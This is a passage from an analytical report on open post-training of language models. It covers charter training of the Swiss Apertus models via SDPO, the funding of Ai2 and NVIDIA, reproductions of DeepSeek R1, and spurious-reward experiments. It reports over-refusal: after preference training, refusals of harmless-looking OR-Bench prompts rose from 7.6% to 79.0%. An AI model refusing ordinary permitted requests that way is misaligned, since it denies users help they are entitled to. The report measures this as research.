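The final stage uses self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The model first answers a prompt without seeing the charter. A judge model, Qwen3.6 27B, then reads the prompt, the answer and all 11 sections of the charter. Instead of giving a score, it writes one or two sentences on how the answer could follow the charter better.

Next, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage receives the prompt together with the criticism. It doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the original answer token by token and calculates how likely each token, and its main alternatives, would be with the criticism in view. Training then moves the current model, which sees only the prompt, toward those probabilities. In simplified form, it minimizes

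$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before token $t$, and $f$ the criticism. The current model is $\pi_\theta$ and the frozen copy is $\pi_0$. The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

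Suppose the model answers the immigration question with "Yes, because…", and the judge's criticism is that the answer should set out the main considerations on both sides. For the first word, the model assigned a probability of 60% to "Yes" and 40% to "People". Given the criticism, the frozen copy assigns 20% and 80%. The divergence at that word is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38, so training makes "Yes" less likely as an opening. If the criticism doesn't change the probabilities for a later word, the divergence there is zero and that word adds nothing to the loss.

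GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It can also turn a difference of a tenth of a point in a judge's score into a large update, which SDPO avoids because it has no scores to normalize. SDPO doesn't protect against a biased judge, though. The charter reaches the model only through the judge's one or two sentences, so a section that the judge rarely mentions will probably have little effect.

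The templates include two instructions to prevent side effects. The judge should recommend a refusal only when necessary, because the model will learn from the advice. The frozen copy must not mention the criticism, or the model might learn to talk about a reviewer the user has never heard of.

The stage needed little compute and no human ratings. It took two hours on 128 GPUs (256 GPU-hours) and ran for 117 steps, each with 64 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The prompts came from a pool of 8,354 safety prompts, and a larger pool brought no measurable benefit. The learning rate was a fiftieth of the one in the smaller model's online DPO, which limited the damage to other skills. A group with a different charter could put its own text into the judge's template, choose suitable prompts and rerun the stage, and few other ways of training a model on a set of values are as easy to copy.

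The team also tried letting the model criticize its own answers. This raised the win rate on the charter test to 73.2%, from 67.4% with Qwen as the judge, but lowered the mathematics score by about 3%, so the team chose Qwen. The choice is defensible for a general assistant, although it put mathematics ahead of the charter in the one stage devoted to the charter. Self-criticism would also have removed the outside model from this stage. Because the code is public, another group could choose differently.

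The larger Apertus model was released without this stage. In early runs, SDPO had made the model worse, especially at mathematics, so the team dropped it. After the release, they traced the problem to a tokenizer configuration that differed between the DPO and SDPO runs. Fixing it made training stable, but charter alignment rose by only 2.4%. The released 70-billion-parameter model has therefore been trained directly on the charter only through the 88 examples in the SFT data.

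### What the charter score measures

Xu and colleagues measure charter alignment with a length-controlled win rate. A judge compares the model's answers with another set of answers to the same prompts, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. Length control corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

The table shows this score and some others after each stage. AlpacaEval is also a length-controlled win rate, but it uses ordinary chat prompts. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that look harmful. The OR-Bench figures come from its hard subset, which includes some prompts that deserve a refusal, so the trend across stages matters more than the figures themselves.

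| Model and stage | Charter alignment | AlpacaEval | MATH | OR-Bench refusals (%) | Average of 37 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B after SFT | 33.4 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 3.6 | 47.3 |
| 8B after reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 20.6 | 39.7 | 7.6 | 49.3 |
| 8B after DPO | 56.8 | 32.7 | 44.6 | 79.0 | 54.8 |
| 8B after SDPO | 66.7 | 42.7 | 41.4 | 81.5 | 55.0 |
| 70B after SFT | 41.7 | 22.6 | 38.0 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
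| 70B after reinforcement learning | 50.9 | 25.9 | 45.8 | 24.7 | 55.3 |
| 70B after DPO | 72.2 | 59.4 | 52.8 | 67.6 | 61.2 |

Most of the improvement in charter alignment came before the charter stage. General preference training added 22.5 points for the smaller model and 21.3 for the larger one. The judges in that stage scored qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness without seeing the charter. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded things like correct mathematics and working code, still added 9.2 points for the larger model, nearly as much as SDPO added for the smaller one. The larger model finished with a higher score than the smaller one, even though only the smaller one went through the charter stage.

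The charter alignment score may mostly reflect how much a judge likes the answers in general. SDPO raised charter alignment by 9.9 points and AlpacaEval by 10.0. Across the seven checkpoints in the table, the two scores have a correlation of 0.93. This is weak evidence, because the checkpoints come from only two training runs and any two scores that rise during training will correlate.

The failed trial on the older 70-billion-parameter model is more informative. The settings that damaged its coding and mathematics also gave it the highest charter alignment score, 50.8, up from 21.9 before training. Two gentler settings preserved those skills but reached only 32.2 and 27.4. Since the charter score can rise while coding and mathematics get worse, general ability can't fully explain it. But all four versions of the model ranked in the same order on chat scores as on charter scores, so the charter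 score seems to track whatever judge models rate highly in a chat answer.

Greater caution may also explain some of the gain in charter alignment. Online DPO raised the smaller model's refusal rate on OR-Bench from 7.6% to 79.0%, and the same stage added most of that model's charter alignment. Reinforcement learning clearly raised both refusals and charter alignment for the larger model, but neither rose much for the smaller one. If the charter test includes many risky prompts, a judge could reward refusals. But SDPO added nearly ten points of charter alignment while refusals rose by only 2.5 points, so caution doesn't explain the whole gain either.

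The rise in refusals is odd because the preference prompts came from Olmo 3. When Ai2 used nearly the same prompts, DPO made its 32-billion-parameter Instruct model refuse far fewer harmful requests. The Swiss team replaced Ai2's answers and labels with its own. The two teams measured refusals on different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the answers and the judge affected refusals more than the prompts did.

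A more charitable reading is that the charter scores are accurate. If the charter largely calls for honest, clear and considerate answers, then a model that learns to give them follows the charter better, whatever training taught it to, and the charter stage would have had less left to add. The repaired run on the larger model fits this reading. It raised charter alignment slightly while the chat score fell by 1.2%, so the two can move in opposite directions, and the small gain may well come from the charter itself.

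A community would need a charter mainly for questions on which good answers differ, such as whether a model should take a side on immigration. A single win rate can't show whether the model follows the charter on those questions. *C3AI* pointed out in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it. A separate score for each of the charter's 11 sections would help. So would a control run in which the judge criticizes answers without the charter or with a different one. If general advice raised the score as much as the charter did, the wording of the charter would hardly matter. Outsiders could do this experiment, because the team has released the templates, the code and the checkpoint from just before the charter stage. The Swiss approach makes its weakest result easy to see and test, which is a good argument for it.

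Language is another gap. Pluralism is one of the project's founding goals, and Apertus learned from text in more than a thousand languages, but the charter stage used an English set of safety prompts and the charter test covers only one language. Before the release, the team manually checked safety in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and found that the model refused less often in Serbian. It may also follow the charter less closely in some languages than in others, and there is no charter score for Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. The French and Italian parts of Community Alignment could supply prompts in two of the missing languages and evidence of what their speakers prefer.

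## The view that open recipes will keep trailing the large laboratories

The Swiss team (Xu and colleagues) writes that fully open models are becoming rarer as development gets more complex and expensive, and that "they still trail their open-weight peers in capabilities". They also acknowledge that the most capable models are closed, so a group that uses only fully open material starts far behind the best models.

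Xu and colleagues hope to close the gap. Sceptics expect it to last because they think outsiders lack computing power, private data, experienced staff and time. Algorithms are a small part of their argument, since Pan found that the free frameworks already offer most of the published methods that developers of large models report using. A sceptic can agree with Ai2 about transparency and with the Swiss about public values, and still expect most people to choose a more capable model that follows somebody else's values.

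### Why the gap might last

When Ai2's chief executive resigned in March 2026, board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". For-profit companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing, and Hilf said the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money. Post-training is cheaper than building a base model, but reinforcement learning can use almost any budget. Ai2 ended both its largest Tülu run and the extended Olmo 3.1 run while scores were still rising because it ran out of compute, whereas a richer developer could have continued.

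Open recipes also can't include resources that their developers never had. A large company can build private reinforcement learning environments, with their own tasks, tools and scoring, and private tests that never leak into anyone's training data. It can also see which answers its users reject. Ai2's nearest substitute for this user data is WildChat, a collection of conversations with another company's chatbot. User data matters for values too, because a company with a popular chatbot can see how people react when the chatbot declines to take a side on immigration, while a small group mostly has to guess. This part of the sceptical case is the hardest to check because outsiders can't see what the companies have.

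Some of the skill is in people's heads, such as the judgment behind Ai2's "vibe tests" of candidate models. Researchers develop that judgment on large training runs, so those who want bigger runs have a good reason to leave a charity or university for a company.

The large laboratories keep training while outside groups work on their next models. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 and reported in October 2026 that Olmo 3's successor was still in pretraining. Publishing a recipe also helps the leading laboratories, which can use whatever works from every open paper and share much less in return. A group that distills its reasoning data from other models, as Ai2 and Nous Research did, has to wait for those models to improve.

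These arguments better support the claim that the gap will last than the claim that it will grow. If outside groups stay a year behind, in a year they will have what the leading laboratories have now, and that will be enough for many uses. Whether it is enough for a community's chatbot depends on what else the community's members could use.

### Ai2 after March 2026

The sceptics' best example is Ai2 itself. Ali Farhadi, its chief executive, announced his resignation on 12 March. According to Hilf, he resigned because he wanted to do AI research at the largest scale. Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring him for Mustafa Suleyman's AI organization, together with Ai2's chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and two senior researchers, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. They were only four of about 200 people, but Hajishirzi co-led Olmo and Krishna led Molmo, Ai2's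 family of models that process images.

Ai2's funding was also changing. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen, had provided for. Unnamed people with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general annual grant to Ai2 with grants for individual proposals, and that they expected it to favor applications over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies, although Hilf's public remarks are consistent with the reported shift. The shift would matter a good deal for post-training, because a general grant lets researchers build a model before anyone knows what it will be used for, while a proposal usually has to name the use first.

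Ai2 also has support from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NVIDIA, which in August 2025 awarded it $152 million over five years to build open models for science. GeekWire described the award as a step beyond Ai2's reliance on Allen's estate. Particle.news' *Allen Institute for AI Launches $152M OMAI Project* puts the NSF's share at $75 million, or about $15 million a year, and says NVIDIA is providing the other $77 million in hardware and software. Hilf said the departures would not affect the project and that Ai2 had already secured the money for all its 2026 programs. By the spring Ai2 was using the project's new computing cluster near Austin, Texas, though GeekWire still described the institute as working "to regain its footing".

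This money is also for applications. NSF expects models trained on scientific data and literature, for fields such as materials science and energy. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports a further grant of about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into a tool for projecting climate change. An Ai2 job advertisement, *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology*, offers $159,650 for research that would combine a model such as Olmo with data on single brain cells. These projects are worthwhile, but none pays for a general assistant that a community could retrain to its own values.

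In a May interview with Ai2, its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said that open models "remain fundamental" to its work. Ai2 has kept releasing them, including four sets in the week starting 30 November. It presented these as a way for researchers to understand how AI systems are built as well as use them.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmicro | 30 November | Five models, 275 million to 2.7 billion | Studying how abilities develop during training |
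| DR Tulu 2 | 1 December | 4 billion | Researching questions through web searches |
| MolmoWeb 2 | 2 December | 4, 9 and 27 billion | Operating a web browser |
| Molmo 3 | 3 December | 4 and 8 billion | Understanding images, including three-dimensional space |

All of these are smaller than the largest Olmo 3. Ai2 also trained DR Tulu 2 from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B rather than from an Olmo model, according to HeadTopics' *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場*. Small models are the right tool for some of this work, since Olmicro lets researchers compare five sizes with the same design and recipe, and few universities could repeat those experiments on a huge model. A sceptic could still see the smaller sizes and the use of Qwen as a retreat, and the next Olmo will be a better test of what Ai2 can still do with large models.

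Small models can also beat the largest ones at particular tasks. In Ai2's own tests, the larger Molmo 3 model estimated distances in a scene within the allowed margin 76% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored below 60%. ENTER.CO's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6* adds that Gemini did better at matching points between images and on some object-outlining tests.

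MolmoWeb 2 is more relevant to values, because Ai2 trained it to refuse harmful requests before opening a page. Mynavi News' *Ai2、ブラウザ操作AI「MolmoWeb 2」公開 有害な依頼を断る判断を学習、拒否率95.5％* (2026) describes two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, with examples of refusals in the second. The test requests included posing as a human in a chat room and publishing a news-style article that misrepresented research. The 27-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from 61.9% to 95.5%. It stayed there after reinforcement learning that rewarded ordinary browsing tasks, while the 9-billion-parameter model's rate fell from 93.7% to 88.9%. Ai2 generated the training examples to resemble the test requests, so the rates would probably be lower on unfamiliar requests. Still, a developer can change what its model refuses to do even if the model trails the frontier.

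### Which obstacles have an answer

Lack of money for computing is the easiest obstacle to overcome, provided the outsider is a state or a chipmaker. Xu and colleagues trained the first Apertus models from scratch on 15 trillion tokens using Alps, a public supercomputer in Switzerland. K2-Horizon, released by the state-backed Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, released by NVIDIA, are each more than ten times the size of the largest Olmo 3. These examples don't help a charity that wants to train at that scale on its own budget. The ATOM Project, a campaign that Nathan Lambert of the Tülu 3 team launched in 2025, more or less concedes Hilf's point by calling for American open-model laboratories with at least 10,000 leading GPUs, about ten times as many as Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

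A small group can build on what these larger institutions release, and realigning a model takes far less computing than training it. The cost of computing is therefore a major obstacle for an outsider who wants the best reasoning model, but a much smaller one for an outsider who wants a fairly good model with different values.

Private training environments are a smaller obstacle than they were. Ai2 trained MolmoWeb 2 on live websites, with another model judging each attempt. For DR Tulu 2, Ai2 stored web pages locally, and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that this cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 in one comparison. Nous Research has also published its own training environments.

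User data is harder to replace. PRISM and Community Alignment recorded the choices of recruited participants, but a company with a popular chatbot gets new data from its users every day. On values, though, a community has an advantage because it can ask its members what they think of the answers, which a large company has little commercial reason to do for a small group such as Romansh speakers.

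Publishing a recipe limits the damage when people leave. Ai2 reported in October that Google had recreated the Olmo 3 7B pretraining run with its own software and chips, so the knowledge needed for that run was not lost when Ai2's staff left. Some researchers also move between open projects. Valentina Pyatkin, who co-wrote *Tülu 3*, is now on the core team of Apertus. But the funders cannot stop a company with a larger cluster from hiring the people who would have designed the next recipe.

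No reply deals very well with the fact that the large laboratories keep advancing. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, posts its experiments publicly as it runs them. Other groups therefore don't have to wait for a paper, but the large laboratories keep whatever lead they had when the experiment began. More efficient training also helps outsiders. Olmo Hybrid, an experimental Ai2 model, matched Olmo 3 7B on a general knowledge test after training on 49% fewer tokens. But Ai2 published that result, so its richer competitors can use it too.

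### NVIDIA as funder and owner

NVIDIA has a stronger financial reason than a charity to keep paying for open models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are designing their own chips to depend less on NVIDIA's, and that NVIDIA sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue. Universities that retrain these models need GPUs, which NVIDIA sells. In August 2026, NVIDIA announced a $6 billion deal with the start-up Poolside to support open AI in the United States, about 40 times the value of Ai2's five-year science project.

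This motive applies most clearly to weights. NVIDIA can sell GPUs to people who run a model without knowing how it was trained, so its support for full recipes may be less secure. However, NVIDIA says it has released more than 250 open datasets. Its strategy also depends partly on who leads the company. Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of open models, resigned as chief executive in November. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported concern among developers that his successor might change course. By early December, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China* was describing him as chief executive again.

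NVIDIA may soon own some of the tools that outside groups share. In September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, which maintains the reinforcement learning framework TRL and runs the site where developers store and share models and data, for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA already maintains NeMo RL, so the purchase would give it two of the main open frameworks. Hugging Face had turned down $500 million from NVIDIA in 2025 because it didn't want a single dominant investor, according to Fortune (2026).

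NVIDIA promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need NVIDIA chips to use it, though its announcement doesn't mention TRL. Diario TI's *El control de Hugging Face* summarizes an opinion article in The Register in which Tobias Mann argues that NVIDIA could keep the site formally open and still favor its own products through better documentation, earlier compatibility or subsidized computing. That might be convenient for the Ai2 cluster near Austin, which runs on NVIDIA chips. A group using other chips, as Google did when it recreated the Olmo run, might get new features late.

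NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. The inquiry may not lead to any action, and on 4 December EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that NVIDIA still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. If TRL got worse under a new owner, developers could maintain their own copy of the code. They would find it much harder to replace the Hugging Face site, where Ai2, Nous Research and the Apertus project all publish their models.

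## Have outside groups reproduced reasoning training?

Hugging Face also led Open-R1, one of the first attempts to rebuild DeepSeek R1 after its release in January 2025. TechTarget's *Ai2's new model more open than DeepSeek* reported that many experts questioned whether R1 was really open source, because DeepSeek had kept the training data private. Open-R1 set out to recreate the missing parts, and several other groups tried the same within months.

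Outside groups could try to reproduce two different DeepSeek results. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its 671-billion-parameter base model, and had trained R1 with both reinforcement learning and some supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It had also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1, using about 800,000 examples. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores of 79.8% for R1 and 72.6% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that imitated it. A Qwen base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%.

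Imitating a teacher model gives a small model a higher score than reinforcement learning does, but a group with its own values may still prefer reinforcement learning, to avoid copying the teacher's opinions. It is therefore important to check which method a group used when it claims to have reproduced R1.

### The attempts of 2025

Hugging Face began its Open-R1 project with imitation, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on about 350,000 of R1's reasoning traces in mathematics, code and science. The model scored 52.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own imitation model of that size. On MATH-500, an easier test, it scored 89.0%, compared with 93.5% for DeepSeek's. Hugging Face had therefore rebuilt DeepSeek's imitation data well enough to train a similar model, but it still relied on R1 to generate the data.

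Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) went further in *OpenThoughts*, running more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose problems, teachers and answers. The resulting dataset has 1.2 million examples. Their best teacher was QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, even though R1 scored higher on the benchmarks, so a group that chooses a teacher by its benchmark scores could easily choose the wrong one.

Other projects used reinforcement learning. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started from the Qwen 32B base model and used the older PPO algorithm with no penalty for drifting from a reference model. It reached 48.1%, slightly more than DeepSeek's 47.0%, and reported using a tenth as many training steps. DAPO started from the same base model and reached 50% in half as many steps as DeepSeek.

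DAPO also shows how much the R1 paper left out. When the team first ran plain GRPO, the score stopped at 30%. The fixes described earlier raised it to 50%, with the last one added, dynamic sampling, contributing the final 8 points. Outsiders who closely followed the published description would have got a much worse model than DeepSeek's without knowing why.

Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScaleR*, combined the two approaches. They took the smallest of DeepSeek's imitation models, with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 problems. To save money, they first limited answers to 8,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000. They put the cost of the run, about 3,800 A100 GPU-hours, at $4,500.

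| Project | Starting model | Training | Data | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Imitation of R1 | 350,000 traces | 52.7 | 51.3, DeepSeek's 7B imitation model |
| OpenThoughts | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Imitation of QwQ-32B | 1.2 million traces | 53.3 (AIME 2025) | 38.0, DeepSeek's 7B imitation model |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 32B base | Reinforcement learning | 129,000 problems | 48.1 | 47.0, DeepSeek's run on the same base |
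| DAPO | Qwen2.5 32B base | Reinforcement learning | 17,000 problems | 50 | 47.0, DeepSeek's run on the same base |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's 1.5B imitation model | Reinforcement learning | 40,000 problems | 43.1 | 28.8, its starting model |

*Scores are percentages on the 2024 AIME unless marked.*

None of these groups repeated R1's full training run. They reproduced smaller versions of it, on models with at most a twentieth of R1's parameters. Every group also started from a Qwen model whose training data is secret, and this turned out to matter a lot.

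### INTELLECT-3

Prime Intellect, the American start-up behind the prime-rl framework, worked at a larger scale. Its first attempt at reinforcement learning on a big model, INTELLECT-2 (May 2025), was mainly a test of training across machines in different locations. It started from QwQ-32B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and raised the 2024 AIME score only from 76.6% to 78.8%.

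INTELLECT-3 followed in November 2025. It started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a Chinese base model with 106 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active for each token. Prime Intellect did SFT on public collections of other models' answers, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, logic, research and software engineering tasks. The work took about two months on 512 H200 GPUs. Prime Intellect released the weights, the framework and the environments.

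The base model's maker had also post-trained it, which allows an unusually fair comparison. By Prime Intellect's measurements, INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME and the maker's version scored 84.6%. On LiveCodeBench, the programming test, the scores were 69.3% and 61.5%. On GPQA, the science test, they were nearly equal, at 74.4% and 73.3%. An outside group had apparently got better results from the base model than its maker did, which Nous Research failed to do with Qwen3 14B. However, Prime Intellect chose the tests and released its model four months after the maker's version. It also needed a cluster that few universities have.

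### Search without the search bill

Mathematics is convenient for reinforcement learning because the model needs only the problem. A research agent has to search the web, read pages and search again, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. McConnon's *Deep research on a dime* describes such agents as gathering and combining information from many sources on their own, sometimes for 30 minutes per question.

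Ai2 trained its first DR Tulu on the live web. One attempt at a question often involves more than 100 searches, and a training run can involve about 10 million. Ai2 paid around $5,000 in search fees for each run, and found that the limits of the commercial search services slowed training more than its own computers did.

For DR Tulu 2, released in December 2026, Ai2 built a framework called DR-Anything that replaces the live web during training. A developer supplies a collection of documents and seeds such as names, facts or pages users clicked on. The framework collects the web pages the agent will need and generates questions and criteria for grading the answers. According to Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2*, it also mixes in irrelevant pages to keep searching difficult. The agent can search these pages through a local index, which ranks them by how well their words match its query. It can also use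 simple terminal commands to find a phrase in a page or read its first lines.

Running searches locally eliminates nearly all the search fees, though the GPUs still cost money. The agent's average wait for search results during an attempt also fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. Ai2 used the saved time for longer attempts, with up to 150 tool calls and 128,000 tokens of context. Earlier open agents had trained with 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and some with as few as 10 calls.

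Goodtech reports that agents trained in a small simulated copy of the web averaged 38.2 on the live web, while agents trained online averaged 35.4. I would not read much into the 2.8-point difference, but if training in simulation made agents much worse on the real web, this comparison should have shown it.

DR Tulu 2 started from Qwen3.5-4B and learned its searching by reinforcement learning alone, on general web questions, then science, then finance. Local Model Watch's *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026) reproduces Ai2's averages over ten research benchmarks:

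| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, the starting model | 30.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, with a page summarizer | 39.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40.8 |
| DR Tulu 2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 67.9 |

The score rose on all ten benchmarks, by between 5.7 and 28.2 points. Ai2 beat the strongest earlier open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, at the tasks it specializes in. That model has 30 billion parameters and comes from Alibaba, a much larger laboratory. Scores ranged from 78.7 on GAIA, a set of practical look-up tasks, to 31.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

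Ai2's phrase "without any distillation" covers only Ai2's own training. The Alibaba model it started from already averaged 30.8 as a research agent, so Alibaba had evidently taught it much of the job, and Ai2 can't know what Alibaba used to teach it. Still, a non-profit used reinforcement learning to produce a large gain on a difficult task, with no stronger model supplying answers to imitate.

Simulation also makes the experiment easier to repeat. The live web changes between runs, so two groups with identical code would train on different search results. Ai2 published its simulated environments, so another group can train on the same pages. That group could also build its own environments. Ai2 found that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve an agent on a new research task. If that task was to report on the effects of immigration, though, whoever picked the documents and wrote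 the grading criteria would have considerable influence over which effects the agent learned to report.

The open agent MolmoWeb 2 learned on live websites rather than in a simulation. Mynavi News reports that reinforcement learning raised the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.8% to 75.3% on one set of tasks on real sites, and from 37.8% to 46.0% on longer tasks. Ai2 warns that changes to the sites or the grading could shift these results.

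### Thirty questions

Most of the claims about R1 rest on the AIME. Each year's set has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a single run will vary by about 9 points (one standard deviation) from luck alone.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that models' scores moved by 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed. When they retested several published models under the same conditions, many of the gains from reinforcement learning on DeepSeek's small imitation models shrank or disappeared, though DeepScaleR kept a clear improvement. Gains from training on reasoning traces held up better.

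Careful developers average many attempts at each question. The DAPO team used 32, which would cut those 9 points to about 1.6. The 1.1-point difference between Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepSeek's run is still well within the noise, but this hardly weakens the claim, since the two are supposed to be equal. A rise from 30% to 50%, or from 30.8 to 49.3 over ten benchmarks, is much too large for noise to explain.

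### Rewards that should not have worked

In mid-2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a more awkward finding. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using correct rewards in some runs and deliberately useless ones in others. Correct rewards raised its score on MATH-500 by about 29 points, rewarding only wrong answers raised it by about 24, and random rewards raised it by about 21.

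A rising score doesn't show that a group has set up its reinforcement learning properly, because a broken answer checker could produce a similar rise.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to this Qwen model's tendency to write its reasoning as Python code, without running it. Before training, it did this in about 65% of its answers, and those answers were right more often than the others. After training with random rewards, the share rose to more than 90%. Random rewards favor no answer on average, but GRPO's clipping limit restricts increases in the probability of unlikely tokens most, so training strengthens whatever the model usually does. When the researchers removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably. Llama and Olmo 2 models, which lacked this useful tendency, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

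The other possible explanation is memorization. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. Qwen completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It completed none from a set published after its release. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards helped on those.

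The 2025 reproductions still have value even if either explanation is right. Several of them also improved results on tests released after their base models. But nobody outside Alibaba could search Qwen's training data to check how much of the gain was real.

### What Olmo 3 RL-Zero can test

Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 RL-Zero with this doubt in mind. They applied reinforcement learning to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model without any SFT or preference training first. They trained separate versions for mathematics, code and instruction following, and one for a general mixture.

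They then repeated the random-reward experiment on it. Correct rewards improved the model and random ones didn't, as one would expect if the Olmo test scores don't reflect memorized answers. A group using this setup can therefore take a rising score as a sign that its rewards are having an effect.

This result doesn't settle why random rewards improved Qwen. The cause could be memorized answers or Qwen's habit of reasoning in code. Olmo 2 had already failed to benefit from random rewards, and perhaps neither generation of Olmo has that habit. An Olmo model with neither the memorized answers nor the habit should fail to improve under either explanation. To separate the two, somebody could add the test questions to a copy of the midtraining data, train a second base model on it, and give both models random rewards. Outsiders can't do this with Qwen, but Ai2 has published what they would need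 to try it with Olmo.

The "zero" in RL-Zero is also slightly misleading. It uses no teacher model during post-training, but some of the reasoning traces in Ai2's midtraining data came from models such as QwQ, so the base model had seen long chains of thought before reinforcement learning began. This is publicly documented, whereas DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero may have had the same kind of help from Qwen's pretraining, and their developers had no way to find out.

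Ai2 says independent researchers have since used its open models to trace where a model's reasoning came from. That work seems more useful than reporting another AIME score.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Even a real gain could mean less than it seems to. Suppose a base model has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem. If it gets $k$ attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

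$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.001$, that comes to 0.1% for one attempt and 64% for 1,024. If reinforcement learning raises $p$ to 0.5, the score on a single attempt rises from 0.1% to 50%, even though the base model could already find the solution given enough attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions its base model could already produce. They compared base models with their trained versions, varying the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts. With dozens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually solved more, because training had made the answers less varied. Training a model to imitate a stronger teacher, however,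 did enable it to solve problems it could not solve before.

If they are right, outside groups have reproduced something fairly modest, and the choice of base model matters more than the training. Imitating a teacher model would also have a real advantage, which would be a problem for a group that wants to avoid the teacher's opinions.

Later work has found exceptions. *ProRL*, by a team at NVIDIA, ran reinforcement learning for much longer and reported that the trained model could solve some problems the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. It is hard to be sure that a large language model's solution is new, since it may be somewhere in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by building a small world where they knew everything the model had seen.

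They trained a small model from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only for correctly formatted attempts that ended with the right letter. On the harder levels, the ordinary step-by-step solution doesn't fit in 256 tokens, so the model has to find shortcuts. For example, it could combine the two rules above and turn "bae" straight into "a". None of its pretraining examples contained a shortcut.

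With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level, three at the next, one at the third and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved hard problems within 16 attempts, including some harder than any it had trained on. The researchers knew the rules, so they could check each shortcut, and most of the new ones were valid combinations of the rules.

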